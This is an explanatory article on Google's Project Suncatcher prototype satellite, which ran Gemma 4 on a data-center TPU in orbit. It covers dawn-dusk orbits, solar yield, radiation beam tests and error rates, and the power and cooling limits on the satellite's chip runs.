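# Google's Project Suncatcher satellite and the first AI response from a TPU in orbit

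## Why Google put an AI chip in orbit

On 30 October 2026 Google announced that a prototype satellite had run the company's AI model Gemma 4 in orbit and sent the model's answer, a haiku about being in space, back to Earth. A SpaceX rocket had launched the satellite on 1 October. The flight is the first test in orbit for Project Suncatcher, Google's research into whether large groups of solar-powered satellites could one day do the work of data centers. Travis Beals (2026), the senior director at Google who leads the project, called the answer "the first-ever AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit" in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*. He also called it a "Hello World" milestone, after the simple program people use to try out a new computer system.

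### The chip and the model

A TPU, or Tensor Processing Unit, is a chip that Google designs for machine learning. The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and running it mostly means multiplying blocks of those numbers together billions of times. A TPU devotes most of its circuitry to this operation, so it can do it faster than an ordinary processor. The satellite's TPUs are called "data center class" because they are the kind Google uses in its data centers, whereas spacecraft usually carry small or specially hardened processors. The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and holds four TPUs, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026).

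Engineers use such chips both to train a model and to run it. In training, the chips process an enormous number of examples and adjust the model's weights slightly after each batch, until its predictions are good. For a large model this occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes how each TPU in Google's data centers has optical connections to its neighbors for this purpose, which carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the chip computes an answer to a prompt piece by piece. A small enough model fits on one chip, which then needs no connections to other chips.

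A lone satellite can do inference, but it cannot test the kind of training that uses a whole data center, because it has no other satellites to exchange results with.

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models: Google publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Google's better-known Gemini models are available only through its own services. Google could have loaded any of its own models that fitted, but because it chose Gemma, outsiders can run the same family of models on the ground and see what sort of answer to expect.

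### Short of power on the ground

In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that demand for AI services exceeded supply, NPR reported. He expected the company's capital spending for the year to reach $180 billion to $190 billion, more than six times the 2022 figure. That money goes into computing infrastructure and chips, which need electricity. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that Google cut the energy used per Gemini query by a factor of 33 within one year, but that the use of AI products grew even faster.

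Power plants and grid connections take years to build. Data centers also take up land, and many use water for cooling. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*, lists power, water and land as the constraints that orbit would avoid, and also cites the backlash companies have faced from local residents and politicians. Albergotti (2025), in *Google wants to build solar-powered data centers — in space*, notes that environmentalists also complain about the greenhouse gases that data centers cause.

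These pressures explain the interest in orbital computing, but they are a weaker reason to pursue it, because they exist in 2026 and the Suncatcher team doesn't expect launch prices that might make the idea economical until the mid-2030s. Albergotti objects that in a decade there may be enough new power on the ground to make orbital computing pointless.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a longer-term case. They assume that demand for AI computing will keep growing for decades, imagine a future in which most of it happens in space, and work backward from there to what engineers should try now. They start from the Sun's output, 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, which is more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production. The number is correct but adds little to the argument, since a satellite near Earth collects only the light that falls on its own panels. Later in the paper, they make the more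 relevant claim that terawatts of computing capacity could fit into the band of low orbits they have in mind. Humanity's average electricity production is somewhat over three terawatts, so if the claim is right, room in those orbits would not limit AI computing for a long time.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues trace the idea of collecting solar power in space to "Reason", a 1941 short story by Isaac Asimov, and to a 1968 technical proposal. Those schemes all faced the difficulty of getting the energy down to the ground. Suncatcher avoids this problem by using the energy where the panels collect it. The satellites would send down the results of computation, and a written answer is very little data.

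### An orbit in almost constant sunlight

Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer it to higher orbits because launches cost less and signals arrive sooner. But the Earth's shadow can block a satellite's solar power there. At 650 kilometers, the altitude in their example, a satellite circles the planet in about 98 minutes and, in an unfavorable orbit, spends about 35 of them in the dark. During that time, it would have to stop computing or run on heavy batteries.

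A satellite can avoid Earth's shadow by using an orbit whose plane faces the Sun. It then travels along the line between day and night and never goes behind the planet. Engineers call this a dawn-dusk orbit because people on the ground below the satellite would see sunrise or sunset.

Keeping it that way takes some care. If the Earth were a perfect sphere, the orbit's plane would stay fixed relative to the stars while the Earth moved around the Sun, and after three months a dawn-dusk orbit would have become a noon-midnight one, with a long pass through the shadow on every lap. But the Earth bulges at the equator, and the extra mass there slowly turns the plane of the orbit. The rate, to a good approximation, is

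rate = −(3/2) × J₂ × (R/a)² × n × cos i

where J₂ (about 0.00108) measures the bulge, R is the Earth's radius, a is the distance of the satellite from the Earth's center, n is the satellite's angular speed and i is the angle between the orbit and the equator. To keep up with the Sun the plane has to turn by 360 degrees a year, or 0.986 degrees a day, in the direction in which the Earth goes around the Sun. At 650 kilometers the equation gives an angle of about 98 degrees: an orbit that passes close to both poles and leans slightly against the Earth's rotation. Any orbit that keeps pace in this way is called sun-synchronous. Operators of imaging satellites have used such orbits for decades, because they bring a satellite over each place at the same local time of day. The dawn-dusk version is the special case in which the local time is about six in the morning and six in the evening.

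Sunlight in a dawn-dusk orbit is almost constant. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, a satellite at this altitude passes through the Earth's shadow for up to about 20 minutes per orbit during roughly three months around one of the solstices, so it loses a few percent of its sunlight over a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that keeping satellites in this one band also increases the communication delay to some places on the ground.

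Google's prototype flies in a sun-synchronous orbit that keeps its panels in almost constant sunlight, according to NPR. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026), a design study for AI services from space, lists abundant solar energy and worldwide coverage as the two basic advantages of orbit. Its proposed space data centers would use similar dawn-dusk orbits, with satellites flying in formation.

### Where the factor of eight comes from

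The figure Google quotes most often for its case is that a solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on Earth (Beals, 2025, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*). Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the more careful claim that the panel receives up to eight times the solar energy per year of one at mid-latitude. They cite the US national solar radiation database and do not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct.

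Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives 1.361 kilowatts, or about 11,900 kilowatt-hours over a year of unbroken sunlight. That is about eight times 1,490 kilowatt-hours, a reasonable estimate of what a square meter of ground in the northern United States receives in a year.

Night accounts for a factor of two in the gap. The atmosphere accounts for the smallest factor, about 1.4, because even on a clear day with the Sun high it reduces the 1.361 kilowatts to about 1. The remaining factor of almost three comes from clouds and from the Sun standing low or off to one side of the panel for much of the day, especially in winter. These last losses vary by location, which is why Google writes "up to". In a desert, where a well-placed panel can receive more than 2,000 kilowatt-hours per square meter in a year, the advantage of orbit falls to less than a factor of six.

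In their cost estimates, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume solar cells that turn 22 percent of sunlight into electricity and cover 90 percent of the panel. Such panels would generate about 0.27 kilowatts per square meter in orbit, so a gigawatt, the scale of the largest AI data centers, would take about 3.7 square kilometers of panel. On the ground at mid-latitude, the same cells would need around 30 square kilometers to produce as much energy over a year, and the data center would still need batteries or another source of power at night. Orbit therefore offers steadier power from a smaller area, but the panels have to be launched, so whether it also saves money depends on the price of launch.

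### From a paper to a first flight

Google made Project Suncatcher public on 4 November 2025, releasing an announcement by Beals and the paper by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Beals told Albergotti that his team had by then spent about a year looking for reasons the idea could not work and had found no obvious ones. Agüera y Arcas conceived the project, Beals and Maria Biggs designed the overall system, and other colleagues worked on the laser links between satellites, flying satellites in close formation, radiation tests of the chips and the future price of launch.

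Google calls the project a "moonshot", its word for research with a large possible reward and a high chance of failure. Beals compared it with the company's quantum computers and Waymo, its self-driving car business. Albergotti chose less flattering precedents, including Project Loon, a plan to deliver internet access from high-altitude balloons, and a contact lens for monitoring glucose. He put data centers in space among Google's less probable ideas but said they might be common in ten years.

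Google turned to Planet, which operates a fleet of Earth-imaging satellites, for the spacecraft. In November 2025, the plan was to launch two prototypes by early 2027 as a "learning mission". Each would carry four TPUs, according to Albergotti, and the mission would test the chips in space and the use of a laser link to share a machine-learning task between satellites. In *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers*, de Selding describes Planet's research and development contract for two small satellites based on Owl, the company's new satellite design, with enlarged solar arrays. He writes that Planet wanted its investors to be excited about the contract but acknowledged that the technology was years away.

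Before the planned pair, Google launched a single satellite, built with Planet, on 1 October 2026, according to Beals (2026) in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, reports that a SpaceX Falcon 9 carried it from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on a flight called Transporter-18. Transporter flights are rideshares, on which many customers' satellites share one rocket. SpaceX is only the launch provider for the project, although it plans orbital data centers of its own. After launch, Planet was to get the satellite working, and then Google was to switch on the TPUs and test them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, reports that the two linked satellites are still scheduled for 2027 if the chips keep working.

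The early flight therefore covers only part of the original mission. It can test the chips but not the links between satellites, because there is no second satellite. Beals described it to NPR as "a very minimal test" to make sure that the chips can run in space, with the aim of operating for a year. In Google's eventual design, each satellite would carry dozens of TPUs and work in a cluster with many others.

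### From one chip to a data center

A week before the launch, *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026) described work on two of the most immediate problems, making sure the hardware survives and keeping it cool. The chip has to withstand the shaking of the launch and then years of radiation, which can wear out its circuits or silently change a number in the middle of a calculation. It also needs power and a way to lose heat in a vacuum, where a fan has no air to move. Once the satellite is in orbit, operators on the ground have to start its systems, then send a prompt and receive an answer during short radio contacts.

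Google has now used a TPU in orbit to generate one AI response, a haiku. People disagree about how much this proves, partly because other companies have also put AI hardware in orbit. Google still has to make many satellites work as one computer. Its illustrative design has 81 of them flying within a kilometer of a central satellite and exchanging data by laser. Nobody will be there to replace failed chips, as technicians do in data centers on the ground. Launch prices also have to fall to a fraction of today's before orbital data centers can compete with those connected to the grid.

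## Testing the chip for launch and radiation

Engineers usually build spacecraft computers around radiation-hardened processors, which resist radiation but are slower than ordinary chips. NASA intends its next hardened processor to have at least 100 times the capacity of current spaceflight computers, according to *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026). Engineers can also fly an ordinary commercial chip and deal with the errors. NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars has both a hardened main computer and a commercial smartphone processor, the Snapdragon 801, which helps it work out its position while software handles the effects of radiation.

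Google took the commercial route with a much bigger chip. A large chip is a larger target for radiation, and small transistors store each bit with little charge. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* that shrinking transistors and falling voltages have made graphics processors, the most common AI chips, increasingly prone to radiation errors. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say instead that sensitivity fell from one generation of transistors to the next, but that this trend stopped at the "5-nanometer" generation. Either way, old results are a poor guide to new AI chips, so Google had to test its own.

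### Ten minutes of shaking

A launch to low Earth orbit lasts about ten minutes. Rojas reports that the spacecraft must withstand intense vibration and sustained acceleration of up to 10 g, ten times the force of gravity, and that a single component such as a TPU can experience 50 to 100 g.

Resonance can make a part shake harder than the satellite around it. A circuit board fixed at its edges has natural frequencies, and if the rocket vibrates at one of them, the middle of the board swings much farther than the frame. At 100 g, a half-kilogram heat sink pulls on its mounts with about 490 newtons, the weight of a 50-kilogram load. Such forces can crack the small solder joints under a chip.

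Engineers look for weak points before launch by bolting a satellite to a table that shakes it at the frequencies of a launch. They repeat the test along three perpendicular axes, because a board that is stiff in one direction may bend in another. Engineers at Utah State University's Space Dynamics Laboratory oversaw such tests in October 2025 for SunRISE, a NASA mission of six small satellites. NASA says the team loaded each spacecraft with propellant to match its launch mass, and that the right pattern of vibration depends on the type of rocket and its payloads.

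Google's team also shook its satellite on all three axes, according to Rojas. Korolov (2026) reports in *Google's first prototype satellite is going up* that the TPUs could handle the vibration and acceleration of launch, and that the team tested the cooling system separately in a vacuum chamber. At least one of the four TPUs, the one that produced the haiku, has since withstood the vibration of the real launch.

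### What radiation does to a chip

Launch lasts only minutes, but radiation affects the chip throughout the mission. Metal shielding stops most of the electrons in low orbit, but fast protons get through, as do galactic cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from outside the solar system. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip in their chosen orbit, shielded by the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum, would absorb about 150 rad a year. A rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram of material. The 750 rad absorbed over a five-year mission would warm the silicon by only about a hundredth of a degree, too little to damage it.

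The slow damage comes from trapped charge. Radiation knocks electrons loose in each transistor's insulating layer, and most of them escape, leaving positive charge behind. This charge builds up over the years and acts like a voltage that is always on, so the transistor begins to leak current or switch at the wrong moment. Logic circuits then use more power and fail to finish steps in time. Each bit in a TPU's main memory is a small charge on a capacitor that the chip has to refresh many times a second, and a leak can drain it before the next refresh. Engineers measure the risk of this damage by the total ionizing dose, the radiation energy a chip absorbs over its life.

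A single particle can also cause an instant error, even in a new chip. It leaves a dense track of free charge as it passes through the silicon, and engineers call any resulting disturbance a single-event effect. If the track crosses a memory cell, the stored bit may flip from 0 to 1 or back. In logic, it produces a brief false pulse, which does harm only if the next circuit stores it. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents an AI chip for satellites, notes that high clock speeds and low voltages make such pulses more dangerous, and that a fault in a shared part such as the scheduler can spread to many of the chip's computing units at once. For one commercial type of memory in geostationary orbit, far above Suncatcher's, it gives a rate of 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ flips per bit per day when the Sun is quiet. At that rate, a billion bits would have four or five flips a day.

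How much a flipped bit matters depends on its position in the number. TPUs often use a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. If the last digit bit of 0.5 flips, the value becomes 0.504. If the first exponent bit flips, it becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸. Faults inside logic can flip several bits at once. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million hours of simulated faults in a modern graphics processor. Most of the bit-flip patterns involved more than one bit, and some faults turned a result into zero, infinity or a marker for "not a number".

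### A TPU in a proton beam

To measure both kinds of damage, Google's team tested a sixth-generation TPU, called Trillium, at the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory at the University of California, Davis. A cyclotron there accelerates protons to 67 million electronvolts (MeV), enough energy to pass through several millimeters of metal. Researchers had run AI workloads under radiation before. Lentaris (2023) describes a plan to do so with a TPU on a development board. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues present their results as the first published for a high-performance AI chip.

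The team left the TPU in a standard Google system with its heat sinks on so it could run at full power. The main heat sink covered the top of the chip, so they aimed the proton beam from below, through about a millimeter of aluminum chassis, a second heat sink and the circuit board. An opening 8 centimeters wide let the beam cover the whole package, including the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, which hold the model's weights. The metal slowed the protons by varying amounts, so they reached the silicon with a range of energies below 67 MeV. A radiation-sensitive film confirmed that most of them got through.

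The beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad per minute. At the lowest rate, the chip would absorb its five-year dose in a little over six hours, about 7,000 times faster than in orbit. At the highest, it would take 45 seconds. Under the beam, the chip ran one of three types of program. Memory tests wrote and read patterns, logged each error and continued. Tests of the computing units used little memory, so any error in them probably came from the logic. The third program ran a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, from start to finish. The team set the computing tests and the transformer to stop at the first significant error so that they could measure the dose per failure.

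The high-bandwidth memory was the first part to be affected by radiation. Its stress tests became irregular after about 2,000 rad, about 2.7 times the expected five-year dose of 750 rad. All the other tests kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose the team tried and 20 times what the mission requires. The team found no permanent failure from accumulated dose. Based on these results, Beals called the Trillium "surprisingly radiation-hard".

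That is fair for accumulated dose. Spacecraft designers commonly ask for a margin of at least two, and the memory clears that with little to spare. If thinner shielding doubled the yearly dose, the margin would fall to 1.3. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so thinning it is a tempting way to save launch weight, although other parts of the satellite can provide some of the protection. The 15,000-rad result also comes from one chip, and chips vary from batch to batch.

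### From dose to errors per year

Google's November 2025 announcement gives only the dose results. The paper by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also reports errors, and these results look less reassuring. They give the average dose per error, so dividing the expected 150 rad a year by that dose gives the number of errors per year. The table shows this number for each kind of error they measured.

| Event | Dose per event | Events per unit per year | Per 1,000 units per year |
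| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent data corruption in a TPU | about 17 rad | 8.8 | 8,800 |
| Uncorrectable error in a TPU's high-bandwidth memory | 44 rad | 3.4 | 3,400 |
| Crash of a TPU | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | 30 |
| Crash of the host server, from its processor | 450 rad | 0.33 | 330 |
| Crash of the host server, from its memory | 400 rad | 0.38 | 380 |

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that triggers no error report. The figure of 17 rad per event is a middle value, since the dose ranged from 14.4 to 20 rad depending on the workload. One rad corresponds to about 7.9 million protons per square centimeter, so the chip had one silent error for roughly every 130 million protons per square centimeter. Most of these errors came from the logic and the small, fast memory on the processor. The team could tell because results were wrong while the error checks on the high-bandwidth memory reported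 nothing.

The table also shows that the host, an ordinary server with an AMD processor that sends the TPU its work, is much more likely to crash than the TPU. With both causes combined, a server would go down about once every 17 months. A crash is obvious, and a restart usually fixes it. But a thousand TPUs would produce about one silent error an hour, and nobody would know which results were wrong.

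### One wrong answer or a damaged model

A TPU that answers one prompt per second handles about 31.6 million a year. With 8.8 silent errors in that time, about one answer in 3.6 million is affected. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the rate at about one in 3 million and consider it probably acceptable. That seems reasonable, since language models often make mistakes for other reasons. The rate depends on how long each answer takes. An answer that takes a minute to compute is exposed to radiation for 60 times as long, so its odds of being affected would be about one in 60,000.

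The estimate also assumes that each error spoils only one answer. This is often true during inference, because the weights don't change and each prompt starts afresh, but a fault can stay in the hardware and spoil later answers too. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a test in which a small AI processor classified pictures while exposed to a proton beam. In one run it got 61 pictures right and then labeled the next 39 "bird", although none of the ten pictures in use showed a bird. The monitors for the program's progress, the network connection, the power supply and the memory looked normal throughout. The device was a programmable chip, which may well fail differently from a TPU. Still, if a similar fault lasted an hour on a TPU answering once per second, it would spoil 3,600 answers. An operator could catch it by regularly sending the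 chip a prompt with a known answer, and clear it by reloading the program and the weights.

Training has no such fresh start. Each of N chips computes a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the weights, from its own share of the data. The chips then average their gradients and all apply the same update:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. An error in g₁ reaches every chip's copy of the model in that same step. Averaging over a thousand chips shrinks a small error, and later steps may correct it, but a value of 10³⁸ is still enormous after averaging. Many training programs also keep running averages of past gradients, so a bad value can distort later updates.

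In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately caused such faults while training small language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults briefly raised the model's error. Others spread "not a number" values through the computation or permanently changed how the weights developed. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training continues, and a large immediate deviation is not necessarily the most harmful.

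Silent errors also occur in data centers on the ground, where most come from defective hardware. *TrainSDC* cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such errors could affect training at Gemini's scale every one to two weeks. Based on the beam test, a thousand TPUs in orbit would have one every hour, at least 168 times as often, and ten thousand would have one every six minutes. The comparison is rough because the beam test counted any significant error, whether or not it would have hurt a training run. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that the effect on training and how well countermeasures work need further study.

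### What protection costs

Error-correcting memory is the lowest-overhead defense, and the TPU's high-bandwidth memory already has it. A common scheme stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which takes an eighth more memory. It can repair one flipped bit in the group. It can detect two but not repair them, so the job has to stop, as Google's did once per 44 rad. *Safe-NEureka* notes that smaller transistors raise the share of particle strikes that flip several bits together. The codes also protect only stored data, so they can't correct errors the chip's logic makes in a calculation.

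Catching errors in logic means repeating calculations or checking them. Running everything twice and comparing the results reveals almost any error, but a third run is needed to decide which result is right. Doing the same work then requires launching two or three times as many chips, panels and radiators. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work, allows a check that takes much less computing. If C = A × B, the row sums of C must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, this check adds less than 0.1 percent to the arithmetic. It must allow for rounding, so it misses small errors, and it doesn't cover the rest of the program.

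Altenbernd and Wiesner instead look for suspicious updates and recompute only the latest training step when they find one. This effectively limited the damage in their experiments. If each step took ten seconds and the detector worked perfectly, a thousand TPUs with 24 silent errors a day would lose four minutes daily, or about 0.3 percent of their time. A real detector will miss some errors and raise false alarms. The *TrainSDC* method also brought training close to a fault-free result when errors were sparse, and kept it progressing under dense errors that ruined an unprotected run.

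Crashes and uncorrectable memory errors call for checkpoints, saved copies of the whole training state from which the chips can resume. Saving often wastes time on copying, and saving rarely wastes more work after each failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is

T = √(2 × C × M)

where C is the time to save a checkpoint and M the average time between failures. In a thousand TPUs, uncorrectable memory errors alone would stop the job about every 154 minutes. If saving takes one minute, the best interval is about 18 minutes, and copying and repeated work together consume some 11 percent of the computing time. With ten thousand TPUs the loss rises to around 36 percent, before counting the time to restart. Faster saving or a way to continue without the affected chip would bring this down. A checkpoint also preserves any silent error that has already reached the weights, so operators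 have to keep older copies too.

Radiation therefore doesn't rule out training in orbit, but larger clusters would lose a larger share of their output to it. Inference on separate chips avoids most of this loss because a failure on one chip doesn't stop the others.

### What the beam left out

All these rates depend on a rad in orbit causing as many errors as a rad in the beam. Cosmic rays make that doubtful, because they include heavy nuclei such as iron. At a given speed, a nucleus loses energy in proportion to the square of its charge, so an iron nucleus, with a charge of 26, deposits almost 700 times as much energy along its path as a proton does over the same distance. It can flip bits that a proton would not, or flip several at once. It can also trigger a latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that may burn it out unless the power is cut. Heavy nuclei add little to the yearly dose,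 so a calculation based on dose barely accounts for their effects. Some laboratories can test chips with heavy nuclei. *NASA Testing Confirms EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Radiation Resilience* (Cox, 2026) describes NASA's heavy-ion test of another company's AI chip at Texas A&M University.

The beam was also steady, whereas radiation in orbit comes in bursts. The belt of trapped protons dips closest to the Earth over the South Atlantic, and a low satellite picks up much of its dose there, in crossings that last minutes. Satellites flying in a tight cluster would cross at the same time, so their errors would coincide. Solar storms can greatly increase the number of particles for a few days, and the Earth's magnetic field gives the least protection near the poles, which Suncatcher's satellites would pass on every orbit. The rate at which a chip receives its dose also affects the result. Trapped charge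 partly leaks away over months, so a chip that takes its dose in hours may look worse than one that takes it over five years. But some kinds of damage need time to develop, and a quick test can miss them.

Google's team also could not reliably count the single-bit errors that the high-bandwidth memory repaired, because the memory reports them only above a threshold that the manufacturer sets. The team does know how often the error correction failed.

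The satellite now exposes TPUs to the actual mix of radiation in orbit. Nexithon Technologies' *Google's Project Suncatcher* (2026) identifies its four chips as Trillium, the generation used in the beam test. If that is right, Google can compare results from orbit directly with those from the beam test; a newer generation would have different transistors and perhaps different weaknesses. According to Stanciuc, the radiation tests in orbit had not yet taken place as of 1 November 2026.

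One satellite will not yield precise error rates, however. If its shielding matches the paper's assumption, it should absorb about 150 rad in its planned year, far below the 2,000 rad at which the memory began to behave irregularly. The satellite can run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes, and a chip makes no calculation errors while it is switched off. Based on the beam test, the expected number of silent errors in the whole year is 0.12 with one such session a day and about 1.8 with a session on every orbit. Even with a session on every orbit, a year without any error would show only that the true rate is probably no more than 1.7 times the estimate. The beam test, by comparison, produced 203 uncorrectable memory errors. The flight is better suited to revealing a large surprise, such as a latch-up or a dozen errors in the first few months.

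## Powering and cooling the chip in orbit

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a satellite running an AI model has to collect enough energy for the calculation and then get rid of nearly the same amount as heat. Stanciuc, citing TechCrunch, reports that the solar panels on Google's prototype generate up to 1 kilowatt and that the satellite can run one of its four TPUs for only about 20 minutes at a time.

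### Where the kilowatt goes

Generating a kilowatt, roughly what a toaster uses, takes about 3.7 square meters of panel with the solar cells that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume. The TPU gets only part of that power because the rest of the satellite needs it too, including the TPU's host computer, the radio, the flight computer and the devices that keep the panels pointed at the Sun. Four TPUs running together would need about four times as much power as one.

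If a run did use the full kilowatt for 20 minutes, it would consume 0.33 kilowatt-hours. Google hasn't reported how often the satellite makes these runs, but an orbit at an altitude of about 525 kilometers takes 95 minutes, so one run per orbit would keep the chip working 21 percent of the time. Even at that rate, the satellite would use only about 5 percent of its total chip time, because the other three TPUs are off. That is enough to find out whether the chips work in space, but the owner of a data center would find it unacceptable, since expensive chips have to stay busy to pay for themselves.

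### Why a satellite in sunlight needs a battery

The orbit keeps the panels in almost constant sunlight, which NPR says eliminates the need for heavy batteries. But according to Stanciuc, Omar Sanseviero, who works on Gemma at Google DeepMind, wrote that the model ran on stored solar energy. Both statements can be true because a satellite can use a battery for two different purposes.

In an unfavorable low orbit, a data center would spend about 35 minutes of each lap in darkness and would need a heavy battery to keep running. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) puts the battery's mass at 4.9 to 9.7 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, before any spare capacity. In geostationary orbit, where eclipses come only in certain seasons but last up to 69 minutes, the battery would be about twice as heavy. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this weight.

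A small battery is still useful in full sunlight because it stores energy while the chip is off and releases it quickly during a run. A battery that supplied the entire 0.33 kilowatt-hours would weigh 2.2 to 4.4 kilograms, based on the same study's assumption of 75 to 150 watt-hours per kilogram for an aged battery. That is little for a satellite the size of a refrigerator. In practice, the battery has to hold less because the panels supply some of the power during the run.

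Engineers would probably make the battery larger than this minimum. One run per orbit means about 5,500 charging cycles a year, and lithium-ion batteries last much longer if each cycle uses only a small part of their capacity. The satellite also needs stored energy whenever its panels point away from the Sun, for example just after it separates from the rocket.

### Fifteen minutes or twenty

Reports differ on how long each TPU run can last and what limits it. Around the time of the launch, NPR reported that heat would limit each run to 15 minutes. Haslam (2026), in *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs*, had given the same figure and reason a week earlier. After the first response came back from orbit, TechCrunch put the limit at about 20 minutes and attributed it to limited power.

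These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because power and heat limit a run in much the same way. While the chip is on, the battery drains if the satellite uses more power than its panels supply. Meanwhile the metal around the chip gets hotter if the chip produces heat faster than the radiator emits it. The time until each becomes a problem is

battery time = usable energy / (power used − solar power available)

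heat time = heat capacity × allowed temperature rise / (heat produced − heat emitted)

and the run has to end when the shorter time is up.

Suppose the TPU and its host draw 800 watts and the solar panels can spare 500. The battery supplies the other 300 watts, so 100 watt-hours of usable energy would last 20 minutes. All 800 watts become heat. If the radiator emits an average of 400 watts, the other 400 warm the hardware. If the hardware absorbs heat like ten kilograms of aluminum, which takes 9 kilojoules to warm by one degree Celsius, it would be 40 degrees hotter after 15 minutes. If 40 degrees is the most it can warm, heat would end the run before the battery ran out. If the radiator emitted 500 watts instead, the hardware would reach that limit after 20 minutes, just as the battery ran out.

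A modest difference in how well the radiator works could therefore explain both published limits. Engineers usually plan for the worst conditions they expect, so they may have raised a cautious 15-minute limit to 20 once they had temperatures from orbit, leaving power as the main constraint. This is a guess, and the two figures may instead describe different operating modes.

A hot chip also draws more power, because transistors leak more current as they warm, and the extra power produces more heat. Slowing the chip down reduces both, but the model takes longer to answer. If the example satellite ran its TPU and host at 500 watts, it wouldn't need the battery, and with the weaker radiator the aluminum would take an hour to warm by 40 degrees. After any run, the battery has to recharge and the hardware has to cool, so the number of runs per day depends on the recovery time as well as the length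 of each run.

### Getting the heat out of the box

Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that more power for computing means "dumping more heat into the confined environment inside of the satellite."

In an ordinary server, a fan blows air through the metal fins of a heat sink. In a vacuum those fins barely help, because most of the infrared light each one emits lands on the fin next to it. The small components around the chip, such as the circuits that regulate its voltage, also lose the air that normally cools them. All of this heat has to travel through solid metal or a liquid to an outside surface that faces space.

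Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose to move the heat with heat pipes. A heat pipe is a sealed metal tube that contains a little liquid, often ammonia in spacecraft. At the hot end, the liquid absorbs heat and evaporates. The vapor flows to the cold end, where it condenses and releases the heat. A fine porous lining called a wick then draws the liquid back to the hot end, much as a paper towel soaks up water. The Google team prefers passive transport like this where possible because it needs no electricity and has no moving parts that could wear out on a satellite nobody can repair.

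The 2025 design study *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* instead describes a system in which small pumps push water past the processors and on to the radiators. The water also serves as radiation shielding. Pumps can carry more heat over longer distances, but they can fail.

Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the radiator must be cooler than the chip, and each joint between them adds to the difference. The total temperature drop is the heat flow multiplied by the total thermal resistance. If a chip at 85 °C produces 400 watts and the resistance is 0.1 degrees per watt, the radiator is 40 degrees cooler, at 45 °C. Halving the resistance would raise the radiator to 65 °C, and it could then be about a fifth smaller for the same heat. This is why the Google team wants better thermal interface materials, the thin layers of paste or metal that fill the microscopic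 gaps between a chip and the part that cools it.

The prototype went through a thermal vacuum test before launch. In such a test, engineers pump the air out of a chamber, usually chill its walls to imitate the cold of space, and run the hardware to see where its temperatures settle. The test can expose a poor joint while engineers can still fix it, but it can't reproduce every condition in orbit. Gravity pulls on the liquid in a heat pipe, so engineers generally have to keep the pipes level on the ground to get a fair result. According to Stanciuc, after Google received the first answer, it still planned to test how the TPUs cope with heat in orbit.

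### How big a radiator has to be

A radiator gets rid of heat by glowing in infrared light, as every warm object does. The power it emits per square meter is

emitted power = ε × σ × T⁴

where σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. The emissivity ε is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the surface emits compared with a perfect emitter. A good radiator coating has an emissivity of about 0.9.

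The table shows the surface area needed to radiate 1 kilowatt of heat with such a coating. The last column accounts for the infrared light the Earth emits, about 240 watts per square meter at its source. It applies to a radiator at an altitude of 650 kilometers, perpendicular to the ground below and out of the sunlight.

| Radiator temperature | Heat emitted per square meter | Surface for 1 kW | Surface for 1 kW, with Earth's heat |
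| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 °C | 377 W | 2.7 m² | 3.1 m² |
| 40 °C | 491 W | 2.0 m² | 2.3 m² |
| 60 °C | 629 W | 1.6 m² | 1.7 m² |
| 80 °C | 794 W | 1.3 m² | 1.3 m² |

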